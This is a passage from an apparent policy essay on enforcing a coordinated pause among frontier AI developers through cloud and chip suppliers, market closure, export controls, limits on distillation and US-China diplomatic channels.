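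### Pressure from suppliers and markets

Alaga and Schuett suggest pressing cloud companies to change their terms of service so that they can restrict a developer's access to computing during a pause. This could stop C within hours if it rents its computers, but not if it owns them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so they would be cutting off a competitor. If they did so by agreement with A and B, C could sue them for an illegal boycott. Alaga and Schuett also advise developers to avoid retaliating against non-participants. A law that required suppliers to refuse service would avoid the risk of a boycott lawsuit.

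Refusing to sell chips to C works more slowly, because C keeps the chips it already has. If C would otherwise triple its computing power every year, three months without new chips would leave it with about 24% less computing power than planned, and a year would leave it with 67% less. Chip suppliers therefore have little influence over a two-week pause but a great deal over a two-year one.

Governments could also close their markets to developers that refuse to pause. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned imports of controlled chemicals from countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Closing markets would stop C from taking A's customers during the pause. It would have less effect on a developer that earns most of its money in China or gives its weights away.

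### Chip controls and distillation

Export controls can slow a foreign developer enough for others to pause, though they don't make it pause too. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power. If its rate of progress also halved, r would fall to 0.5 and a three-month lead would allow a six-month pause.

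Forecasts of the controls' effects vary. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. In May 2026, Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten the controls and disrupt distillation, and The Decoder reports that the company thinks this could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures because they would weaken its competitors.

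Earlier predictions give some reason for scepticism. The think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that the gap should widen as the controls took effect, but a year later scaling01's estimate of the gap was below the average since 2023. The controls also push Chinese companies to use domestic chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models.

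Developers can do more about distillation by themselves. They can look for fraudulent accounts and release their strongest models to fewer people. 祁 observes that American companies are already trying to limit how far their capabilities spread. Coordinated pausing would help, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use.

### Contacts between the United States and China

The surest way to include China's developers would be an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments, with each enforcing the pause at home. By late 2026, the two governments had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House said the next exchange would take place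 by November, and the Chinese government said it would take place in November. Public reports by early December did not make clear whether it had happened.

China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel.

None of this commits either country to a pause. The quoted statements don't mention stopping or slowing AI development, and no public Chinese statement is known to endorse a pause. The closest was Xi's remark at the summit that AI must develop under human control, but a government could accept that principle and still want its companies to train models as fast as they can. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi's remark with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

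If A's model failed its cyberattack evaluation, American officials could use the channel to warn China that similar models might soon have the same ability. This warning would serve as the notification step of coordinated pausing, but Moonshot would have no duty to stop. Officials might hesitate to send it because it would reveal what an American model could do.

The Cold War offers a modest precedent. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than seven weeks later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, more easily than anyone can yet monitor a training run.

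Stopping everyone at today's level would also keep China's developers behind, so China would probably want something in return, such as more access to advanced chips. But that access would help Chinese developers catch up faster if the agreement later collapsed. tilmanr and Schaeffer think American companies should slow down together even if no deal with China is possible.
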